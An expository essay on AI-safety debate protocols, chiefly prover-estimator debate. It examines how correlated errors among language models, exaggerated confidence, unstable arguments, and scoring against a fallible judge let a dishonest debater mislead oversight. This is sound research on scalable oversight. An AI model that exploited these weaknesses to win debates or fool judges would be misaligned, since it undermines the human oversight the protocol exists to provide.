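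The prover also has to work through her whole argument, whereas a debater only has to expand the path that her opponent chooses. And the method still can't help with a long argument whose result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, because the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this general type works for all computations.

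They suggest that people could make many tasks stable by adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### Building stability from independent evidence

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate relied on the same idea. In its Theorem 8.3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced each question to the judge with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. John von Neumann had used this technique to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each of 99 pieces of evidence is right two times in three and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about one time in 3,200. In the theorem, ρ was 1/2, so errors would halve at each level instead of growing.

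This depends entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose a conclusion requires three claims to be true, and each piece of evidence has a 10% chance of being wrong. The table shows the chance of a wrong conclusion when each claim rests on one piece of evidence, and when each claim rests on a majority vote of nine pieces.

| Evidence for each claim | Independent errors | Worst possible grouping of errors |
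|---|---|---|
| One piece | 27% | 30% |
| Majority of nine pieces | 0.3% | 54% |

In the worst case, errors come in groups of exactly five, just enough to overturn one of the three votes. Each vote then fails 18% of the time, and no two fail together, so at least one fails 54% of the time. Adding evidence has made the argument less reliable than it was with a single piece for each claim.

The corrected version of July 2026 allows for such groupings in its definition of stability and drops Theorem 8.3. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose conclusion can change. If Bob gets all the answers in a sensitive block wrong at once 5% of the time, he also gets the conclusion wrong 5% of the time.

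Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in 2025 that questioning the judge can't establish whether evidence is independent. A judge can check whether each study reported its figures correctly, but the figures don't show whether, if one study is misleading, the others probably are too, for the same reason. Independence matters for safety because, although their protocol discourages lies even when an argument is unstable, using majority votes to stabilize the argument can create a new problem. If the evidence isn't independent, the answer to the new question may differ from the answer to the original one, and Alice would then earn points for being wrong. They suggested that debaters might argue about how the evidence is related, but left open whether a human judge could decide such an argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees just three pieces of evidence can tell if they are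 independent.

The corrected definition doesn't remove this problem for an inductive argument. A vote of 66 to 33 has a ρ of 3.9 whether or not the studies are independent. If all 66 favourable studies used the same faulty patient register, the drug may be useless even though every subclaim of the form "this study was favourable" is true and the argument for "most studies were favourable" is stable. Stability protects against errors about the subclaims, but not if the debaters have agreed on a bad rule for inferring from the studies whether the drug works.

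### What correlated evidence is worth

A standard result in statistics shows how much correlation reduces the value of evidence. Suppose *m* estimates of the same quantity each have an error with variance *v*, and every pair of errors has correlation *c*. The variance of their average is

v/m × [1 + (m − 1)c]

The average of *k* independent estimates would have variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the *m* correlated ones are worth:

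k = m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

As *m* grows, *k* approaches but never exceeds 1/*c*. Even if the correlation is only 0.01, any number of items provides at most as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

| Number of items | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

These figures describe the precision of an average, and a majority vote can do considerably worse. Suppose each item is wrong 10% of the time and errors are independent, except that about once in 900 questions all the items are wrong at once because they share a source. The correlation between any two items is then about 0.01. A vote among 99 fully independent items with the same error rate would fail less than once in a billion billion questions, but a vote among these items fails about once in 900, and adding items doesn't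 help. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, discusses a similar example. A judge who checks items one at a time finds 10% of them wrong whether or not they share a source. To notice the shared source, the judge would have to compare several items on each of many questions with known answers.

### Studies that share data

Some kinds of dependence between studies, such as shared patients, leave a record. If two studies of the same size share half their patients, the chance errors in their results have a correlation of about 0.5. Thirty such studies, each sharing half its patients with every other, provide about as much evidence as two independent studies, since 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9.

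Alice assumed that her thirty studies were independent when she calculated 65 decibans of evidence that the drug works. If all thirty overlapped in this way, a similar discount would leave roughly 4 decibans. With the prior of 20%, the chance that the drug works would be about 40%, whereas Alice had been practically certain. Bob could win this point in an ordinary debate, because the judge can compare the lists of patients.

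It is harder to show a judge that studies share a bias. Researchers may all have used a questionnaire that overstates the drug's benefits, or journals may have rejected disappointing results. The correlation is still real, but nobody can measure it from a list of patients. Alice and Bob would have to estimate it from other fields or other drugs, and could disagree about which are comparable.

### Models that share mistakes

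If the evidence consists of opinions from AI models, researchers can measure the correlation by giving the models questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies.

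Later studies express such results as an equivalent number of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences are related, and scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only a small part of this gap. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On a task closer to inductive reasoning, choosing the more plausible of two explanations, the panel was equivalent to 2.5 independent judges and was less accurate than its best member.

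Stronger models can provide less independent evidence than weaker ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on the same kind of task, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent but didn't always make the verdicts more accurate, because the weak models were wrong more often. On one dataset, the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, while the majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time.

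The same pattern appears when models estimate quantities and probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less independent evidence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million rough estimates of unknown quantities from 15 open models. Thirty answers from one model were typically equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging them reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by at least 74%.

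Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see one another's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of the answers had fallen by 93%, but their shared error was practically unchanged. Models can therefore come to agree without becoming more accurate. The result doesn't show that AI debate would fail in the same way, because these models were cooperating, not competing before a judge.

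A panel can be more accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that labelled products in online shops. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any of the 21 alone. When a vote gives the wrong answer, one of the models may still have given the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Debate could in principle do better than a vote in these cases, because a model in the minority could explain why the others are wrong, if the judge can follow the explanation.

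That requires debaters who make different mistakes. Prover-estimator debate instead assumes debaters with the same knowledge, such as copies of one model. Copies also tend to share false beliefs, and neither debater has a reason to challenge a claim that both think is true.

### Which honest arguments does stability exclude?

Beth Barnes raised this problem in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She called the stability requirement "pretty strong" because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was commenting on the 2025 definition, which required errors to shrink from one level to the next. The corrected definition allows errors to grow, so an argument with a few necessary steps is now acceptable. But a long proof still has a large ρ, so the reward for giving it is small.

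Barnes saw a trade-off between stability and compactness, meaning how short the argument is. She thought the most important factor was how quickly the judge learns which debater is dishonest as the debate moves through the tree. A debate can succeed with a short, unstable argument or a long, stable one, but a long, unstable one gives the judge almost no basis for a decision.

Irving agreed with her broader point that the protocol shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. He replied to her comment on proofs that the protocol requires stability, compactness and an Alice who can answer her own subclaims. He didn't dispute that this leaves out many proofs. Brown-Cohen and Irving say in the post that they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

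Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude unstable arguments because, where evidence is noisy, they consider an argument inherently unreliable if a tiny change in the probability of one subclaim could overturn it. They point out that scientists who combine the results of many studies often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Li and colleagues likewise think people should be suspicious of an argument that is very sensitive to single pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step.

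This defence works well for the dispute about the drug, but less well for proofs. A judge who is only 99% sure of each of thirty independent steps has good reason to distrust the conclusion. If the judge can check each step with practically no chance of error, the conclusion is secure. But ρ is 30 in both cases, because it depends on the rule and the answers, not on how well the judge can assess each step.

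Barnes thought that honest debaters might often find better arguments. In her experiments with physics problems, they could perhaps have used more independent lines of evidence. For instance, a debater might solve a problem once with conservation of energy and again with forces, although both solutions will be wrong if the debater has misread the diagram. She also thought it was easy to find knowledge for which no compact, stable argument exists, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing translated texts. It is unclear how common such cases are.

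Jacob Pfau suggested studying this with debaters who can see a textbook's proof of a theorem and a judge who can't. The judge would have to decide whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. The dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking every step wouldn't show which proof is the textbook's. The honest debater would have to argue that one proof is more natural or clearer than the other, and Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for such a claim.

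## Whether a judge can score a probability estimate

Alice and Bob may have no record of how often useless drugs get favourable results, but each can still give a numerical estimate. If developers had a fair way to score these estimates, they could reward the debater who estimates better, and the judge wouldn't need to follow the reasoning behind either estimate.

### Why winning is the wrong reward

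Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem when they let debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, given everything anyone knows. The honest debater says 98% and a rival says 99.99%. If the judge then learns whether the claim is true and picks whoever was closer as the winner, the rival wins 98% of the time. Debaters trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate their confidence.

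The fix was to train debaters on a score instead of on wins. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to what turned out to be the case:

| The claim is | Chance | Honest debater (98%) | Rival (99.99%) | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 98% | ln 0.98 = −0.0202 | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| False | 2% | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | +5.298 |

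The honest debater's average lead is 0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298, or about 0.086 nats. A nat is about 4.3 of Good's decibans. The lead is a weight of evidence because it measures how much better one debater predicted the outcome than the other did.

The honest debater gets this lead from rare, large gains. The rival stays slightly ahead until a claim turns out false, and there is a 50% chance that the first 34 claims all turn out true. Training on a few dozen claims could therefore still teach debaters to exaggerate.

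A scoring rule is *proper* if debaters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a debater believes a claim has probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected logarithmic score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is highest when *p* = *q*. The other common proper rule is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and the expected score is

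q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The debater's report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The distance must be squared because, if the penalty were the unsquared distance, a debater who believes 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

The two proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. In the example with 98% and 99.99%, the honest debater's average lead under the Brier score is only 0.0004. The logarithmic score penalizes the rival much more, but it also magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a debater rightly gives 99.99% to a true claim and the judge rules it false, the debater loses 9.2 nats, over a hundred times the honest debater's average lead under that score in the example.

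### Answers that depend on each other

Scoring each answer separately can misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that claims A and B together refute the honest answer. The honest debater is sure, for other reasons, that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% probability, a judge who multiplies the two numbers concludes that the refutation has a 25% chance of being right.

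Barnes and Christiano's rule is that when one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each question on the assumption that the asker's answers to the earlier ones are correct. The honest debater then gives A 50%, and gives B 0% on the assumption that A is true. The product is 0, which is what the honest debater believes about the refutation. Under the logarithmic score, the scores for such a chain of answers add up to the score for the whole combination, since

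ln P(A) + ln P(B | A) = ln P(A and B)

A debater might say that B has a 0% probability if A is true. (Prover-estimator debate gets the same information from Bob's joint distribution.) If A turns out false, whether B is true doesn't test that estimate. Each further condition leaves fewer cases in which anyone can score the answer.

### Scoring against the judge's verdict

All these calculations assume that somebody eventually learns whether the claim is true. In a debate, the judge's ruling usually has to stand in for that knowledge. This works for a claim about which version of a library is installed, because the judge can look it up.

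If the judge has only an opinion to score against, a proper scoring rule rewards debaters for predicting that opinion. As in prover-estimator debate, a judge who rules "true" whenever a claim seems more probable than not rewards exaggeration. On every such claim, a debater who says 99.99% beats an honest debater who gives a lower probability.

The judge could state a probability instead, and the developers could use it to weight the two possible scores. If the judge says 90%, a debater who reports probability p scores 0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p), which is highest when p is 90%. The debaters then learn to reproduce the judge's probabilities, including any systematic errors. A debater who knows that the right figure is 60% scores lower for reporting it than for reporting 90%, unless the debate first changes the judge's mind.

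### Scoring against a better-informed judge

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training one model, the predictor, to predict what a judge will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, gives the judge the argument that will move them furthest from that prediction. The predictor then updates its prediction, the adversary argues again, and this repeats until the predictions stop changing. Training scores each prediction against the judge's final belief. After training, developers discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions directly.

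The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. A trader might be able to change an event's probability and bet on the change beforehand. If the price is stable even though such traders exist, it must already reflect anything they could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the arguments correspond to the traders' actions.

To use invented numbers, suppose the judge would put the probability that Alice's drug works at 90% after hearing about the twenty favourable studies, then 30% after hearing that journals reject disappointing results, then 45% after hearing that half of the trials were registered in advance, so their failures couldn't be hidden. If nothing else would change the judge's mind, a well-trained predictor outputs 45% from the start.

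But readers of the post pointed out that the judge can settle on a wrong answer. Hubinger accepted that a judge might find some false arguments more convincing than true ones. The judge may also not have time to hear enough. One reader imagined a judge who can inspect a row of coins only one at a time and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. Suppose 700 of 1,000 coins are heads and the adversary reveals ten at random. The judge sees about seven heads, adds 495 for the other 990 coins, and settles on about 502, so a perfect predictor of the judge's answer would also give about 502.

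A judge who generalised from the ten coins would get much closer to 700, but would then have to trust that the sample was random. In another example from the same discussion, an adversary claims to have picked two of a hundred numbers at random, 20 and 30, and concludes that the hundred numbers must add up to about 2,500. It actually picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. The judge can check both numbers but not how the adversary chose them.

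Hubinger suggested shortening long arguments by letting the adversary cite the predictor's answers to other questions. This works for long sums, where the judge can follow the halving procedure using the predictor's totals, because each list is shorter than the last. But in general, the citations might be circular. The adversary could support "8 − 5 = 2" with the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that with the predictor's belief that 8 − 5 = 2. A reader thought the method much less natural for questions where it isn't obvious what counts as a simpler case. The dispute about the drug seems to involve such a question, since one can estimate the number of useless drugs from the drugs' results, and the performance of useless drugs from a prior guess about which ones are useless.

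The training may also fail to converge. An adversary facing a perfect predictor can't get any reward, so it may do better by varying its arguments unpredictably. Hubinger replied that an adversary optimizing only its current move wouldn't do this, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether his proposed methods for training such an adversary would work.

### Checking that estimates are consistent

A judge can detect some mistakes in probability estimates without knowing the outcome or having an opinion about the right probability. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The model must then put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament. If it puts that chance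 at 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

Very good estimators can fail such checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who should win, but it changed the program's evaluation noticeably in about a fifth of the positions they generated and drastically in a few. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended.

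A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows exactly what consistency checks can test. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains it in terms of bets. Suppose a forecaster has to buy or sell bets at prices equal to their stated probabilities. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. For example, if the forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, somebody can sell them a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents. The forecaster pays $1.20, and at most one ticket pays out a dollar. By the theorem, no Dutch book exists if and only if the stated probabilities fit some single probability distribution. So if a set of estimates allows no Dutch book, no other consistency check on those estimates can find anything wrong. Andrews points out that the distribution they fit could still be terrible.

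The figures for the drug show how little this may settle. Alice and Bob both start from 20%, and both expect a working drug to get a favourable result 60% of the time. They disagree only about useless drugs. Suppose the real figure for those is 40%:

| | Alice | Bob | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useless drug gets a favourable result | 20% | 55% | 40% |
| The next study is favourable | 28% | 56% | 44% |
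| The drug works, if that study is favourable | 43% | 21% | 27% |
| The drug works, if it is unfavourable | 11% | 18% | 14% |

Each column is consistent. Alice's last two figures, weighted by 28% and 72%, average to her prior of 20%, and Bob's do the same with his weights. Nobody could make a Dutch book against either of them, yet all four estimates in each column are wrong. Consistency checks also wouldn't reveal an error in the shared prior of 20%.

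Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea of a sure profit into a score. They imagine a market that pays traders according to the logarithmic score, and measure the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecaster's prices. If a forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

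−2 ln [ √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ]

This measure is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%. Both pairs miss 100% by 10 points, but the same error counts for more near certainty. Unlike the consistency checks between rounds in prover-estimator debate, this check doesn't lead to a ruling by the judge.

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites more than half the time, counting a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. The check on conditional probabilities, which compares P(A) × P(B | A) with P(A and B), predicted accuracy best, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The check on opposites was much less reliable, and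 its correlation was slightly in the wrong direction on one set of questions. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested only a limited range of forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

That correlation doesn't mean developers can make a forecaster accurate by rewarding consistency, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass a particular check, the forecasts passed that check more often but didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

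Newer models pass simple checks more easily. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them, such as never making a bitcoin price above $220,000 more probable than one above $200,000. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found many inconsistencies in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, which answered each question separately. They compared several ways of fixing this:

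| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts | −100% | +4.0% |
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −100% | −2.8% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −42% to −53% | −6.6% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts | −83% to −86% | −9.3% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model was the most accurate, partly because it read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A judge may likewise need the debaters' reasons to decide which of two inconsistent numbers should change. But Yuan and colleagues trained their model on questions with known outcomes, so their result doesn't show that reconciling forecasts improves accuracy where there are no outcomes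 to learn from.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Economists have another way to handle missing outcomes, called *peer prediction*. It scores people on how well their reports predict what someone else reports about the same thing.

Suppose two reviewers independently read a study and say whether it is sound. Half of all studies are sound, and each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks the study is sound should put the probability that the other agrees at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The scheme treats a report of "sound" as a forecast that the other reviewer has a 68% chance of saying "sound", and a report of "unsound" as a forecast of 32%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, if the other reviewer is honest, an honest report scores −0.63 on average and a false one scores −0.90. Honest reports therefore score higher on average, although nobody ever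 learns whether the study is sound.

However, if both reviewers always say "sound" without reading anything, each scores ln 0.68, or −0.39, which is better than the score for honesty. The scheme also depends on the 50% and 80% figures, and debaters dispute numbers of this sort.

A *self-resolving prediction market* applies the same idea to a series of forecasts. Traders state their probabilities one after another, the market closes at an unpredictable moment, and the organisers score earlier forecasts against the last one. This rewards traders for predicting what a later, better-informed trader will say. But traders can also profit by repeating a popular opinion if the last trader has no new information or if everybody expects the others to repeat it.

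This weakness of peer prediction is worse with AI models because they share so many mistakes. Two copies of one model would often make the same error without colluding, and peer prediction would reward them for agreeing. Developers also couldn't simply score each debater against its opponent, because a debater could then lower the opponent's score by giving a strange answer. Developers would need a third forecaster with independent information.

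### Records on questions that did resolve

Developers could also give a model many questions whose outcomes will become known, and use its record on them to decide how far to trust its probability estimates elsewhere. By 2026, the forecasting records of the best AI systems rivaled those of the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on the website Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the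 best human forecasters*).

The results also depend on the type of question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in May 2026 on questions generated from data series such as share prices. On questions from prediction platforms, which more often need judgment about one-off events, no system ranked above the typical superforecaster until July. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would have done.

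To decide whether to believe a debater who says 90%, a judge needs to know how often the model's past 90% claims turned out true, which these rankings don't directly show. Any forecaster can get a high hit rate on easy questions, so, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, the scores are meaningful only when forecasters are compared with one another. The scores also depend on both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. If 30% of claims are true, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone tell which claims are true.

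### How many rulings it takes

Suppose one debater assigns a probability of 90% to every claim in a long series, the other assigns 95%, and one of them is exactly right. Each false claim favours the first debater by a factor of 2, while each true claim favours the second by a factor of only about 1.06. After twenty rulings, the judge should expect two false claims if the first debater is right and one if the second is, so chance can easily hide the difference.

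For the judge to have only a 5% chance of picking the wrong debater, whichever is right, the number of rulings has to be about

[1.645 × (√(0.90 × 0.10) + √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05]² ≈ 290

A value drawn from a bell curve is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average 5% of the time. In 290 rulings, the judge should expect about 29 false claims if 90% of claims are true and 14 or 15 if 95% are, and can set the cutoff at about 20. Telling 99% from 99.8%, a difference that matters in a 30-step argument, takes about 900 rulings.

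These figures assume that the claims are independent and the judge's rulings are correct. If the outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, 300 of them provide only as much evidence as about 75 independent ones. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in twenty and accepts no false ones, claims that are true 95% of the time pass about 90% of the time. A debater who estimated 90% would then look better calibrated than one who correctly estimated 95%, however many rulings the judge made.

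So a judge can't test a single estimate, such as Bob's 55%, by ruling on it alone. The judge has to group it with hundreds of other claims, and a good record on the group is evidence about this claim only if the debater is about as reliable on it as on the others.

### Questions that never resolve

Researchers have begun to test how far forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought top superforecasters were still better at such questions. This is a concern for debate, where conditional estimates, such as the two that make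 up a likelihood ratio, are common.

Forecasters with excellent records, both human and AI, may still do badly in an unusual field. Top forecasters of both kinds have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts reply that a 5% event should happen one time in twenty, and that the many misses about AI may amount to a single error, because AI abilities tend to advance together. If so, the judge has far fewer independent tests of these forecasters than the number of questions suggests.

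Long-range questions are harder still to test. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single study of forecasts over twenty-five years, and the forecasters were people.

"The drug works" is a causal claim, and accurate forecasts may not show whether it is true. A model could correctly predict that patients who take the drug will recover more often, but that might be because healthier patients are more likely to take it. To test causal forecasts, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. They can then see what difference the decision made and whether AI systems predicted it. A randomised trial makes a similar comparison for a drug by assigning it to patients at random. If Alice and Bob disagree about a trial that somebody could still run, they can state their forecasts and wait for the result. But if they disagree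 about how much thirty old studies prove, the judge may have only a good record on other questions to rely on.

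## Disagreements over priors and reference classes

Until now, Alice and Bob have shared a prior of 20%. Suppose instead that Bob thinks only one in a hundred drugs of this kind works, but they agree about every study and agree that the results are ten times more probable if the drug works than if it doesn't.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 1% |
| Odds before the evidence | 1 to 4 | 1 to 99 |
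| Odds after a likelihood ratio of 10 | 10 to 4 | 10 to 99 |
| Probability that the drug works | 71% | 9% |

Alice and Bob reach opposite verdicts, though neither has misread a study or made an arithmetic mistake. Two further favourable studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would take Alice to 96% and Bob to 48%. The gap between them would stay at about 14 decibans, because they add the same weight of evidence to different starting points.

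Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether two reasonable people can stay in this position.

### Why people with the same prior should agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have very different information. *Common knowledge* is a demanding condition, because Alice has to know Bob's probability, Bob has to know that she knows it, she has to know that he knows that, and so on.

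One of Aumann's examples, put in terms of numbers, shows how two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is either 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether it is in the lower or the upper half. Bob learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1, so Alice gives the claim a probability of 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out 4, gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure.

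Now Bob announces his 1/3. If the number were 3, Alice would learn that it wasn't 4, and her probability would drop to 0. Instead she repeats "1/2". Bob concludes that the number is 1 or 2, and changes his probability to 1/2 as well.

The proof starts with the set of all possibilities consistent with what is common knowledge. This set divides exactly into the situations Alice could be in, and in each of them she gives the claim the same probability, q₁. So the claim's probability over the whole set is also q₁. The same reasoning for Bob gives q₂. Since they have the same prior, q₁ = q₂.

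Reaching agreement might still take an absurdly long conversation. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to prove this and found the opposite. For two people with the same prior to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

1 / (δε²)

messages. To get within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten, that is 1,000 messages times some constant. The bound doesn't depend on how much either person knows, and the messages can be as short as two bits. The computation is harder. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power takes a time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion in the same example, and he concedes that this isn't practical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this type to estimates of several quantities at once.

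An estimate that people agree on in this way can still be inaccurate. Suppose Alice sees one coin and Bob sees another, and the claim is that both landed the same way up. Each says 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing more by exchanging estimates, although their two observations together would give the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that one question Aaronson's result leaves open is when the agreed estimate is roughly correct. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who exchange opinions about the best action until they agree. The value of the action they settle on can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

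Two copies of one AI model probably come closer to sharing a prior than any two people do. But Aumann's theorem applies to people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, and in a debate each side gains when the other loses. The judge also has a prior, which may differ considerably from the debaters'.

Aumann had doubts about the shared prior. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often strongly disagree about probabilities, and that one might take his theorem as evidence that their priors differ. He didn't think this was conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic biases. Aaronson argued for giving up the assumption of a common prior if neither communication nor computation explains lasting disagreement. In his example, children who go to Sunday school aren't updating a shared prior over possible religions, since their teachers are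 partly giving them their priors. He also couldn't see what would determine the one correct prior, since neither human genes nor the physical world nor mathematics seems to fix it.

### Asking where a prior came from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what somebody has to believe in order to keep their own prior when another person's is different. He gives each person a *pre-prior*, a set of beliefs about the world and about how people come to have their priors. Alice's prior p for a claim E then has to match her pre-prior q, in the sense that

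q(E | Alice has prior p and Bob has prior p′) = p(E)

Her prior must equal her pre-prior updated on which priors she and Bob ended up with.

Hanson imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. Neither can believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was equally likely to have switched their priors, because Hanson's condition would then force the two priors to be the same. Each has to believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe was more probable, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only so far as it varies with their own. This is very hard to believe if the priors come from genes for optimism or pessimism, because genetic inheritance is random and has nothing to do with cosmology.

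A judge could use this argument to question the debaters. If Bob's 1% comes from years of reviewing failed drugs, it rests on information he can share. If it comes from a prompt telling him to be sceptical, he has no reason to prefer it to Alice's 20%. But Hanson doesn't assume that pre-priors are the same, so two people can still disagree if they have different theories about where their priors came from. The argument also doesn't determine which number they should adopt. Aaronson replied that calculating what you would expect with someone else's prior is very different from making that expectation your own.

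### Whether more evidence brings people together

Another hope is that priors stop mattering once there is enough evidence. In the example at the start, suppose ten further studies all come out favourable, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Alice and Bob will both be over 99.9% sure that the drug works, although their log odds will still be 14 decibans apart.

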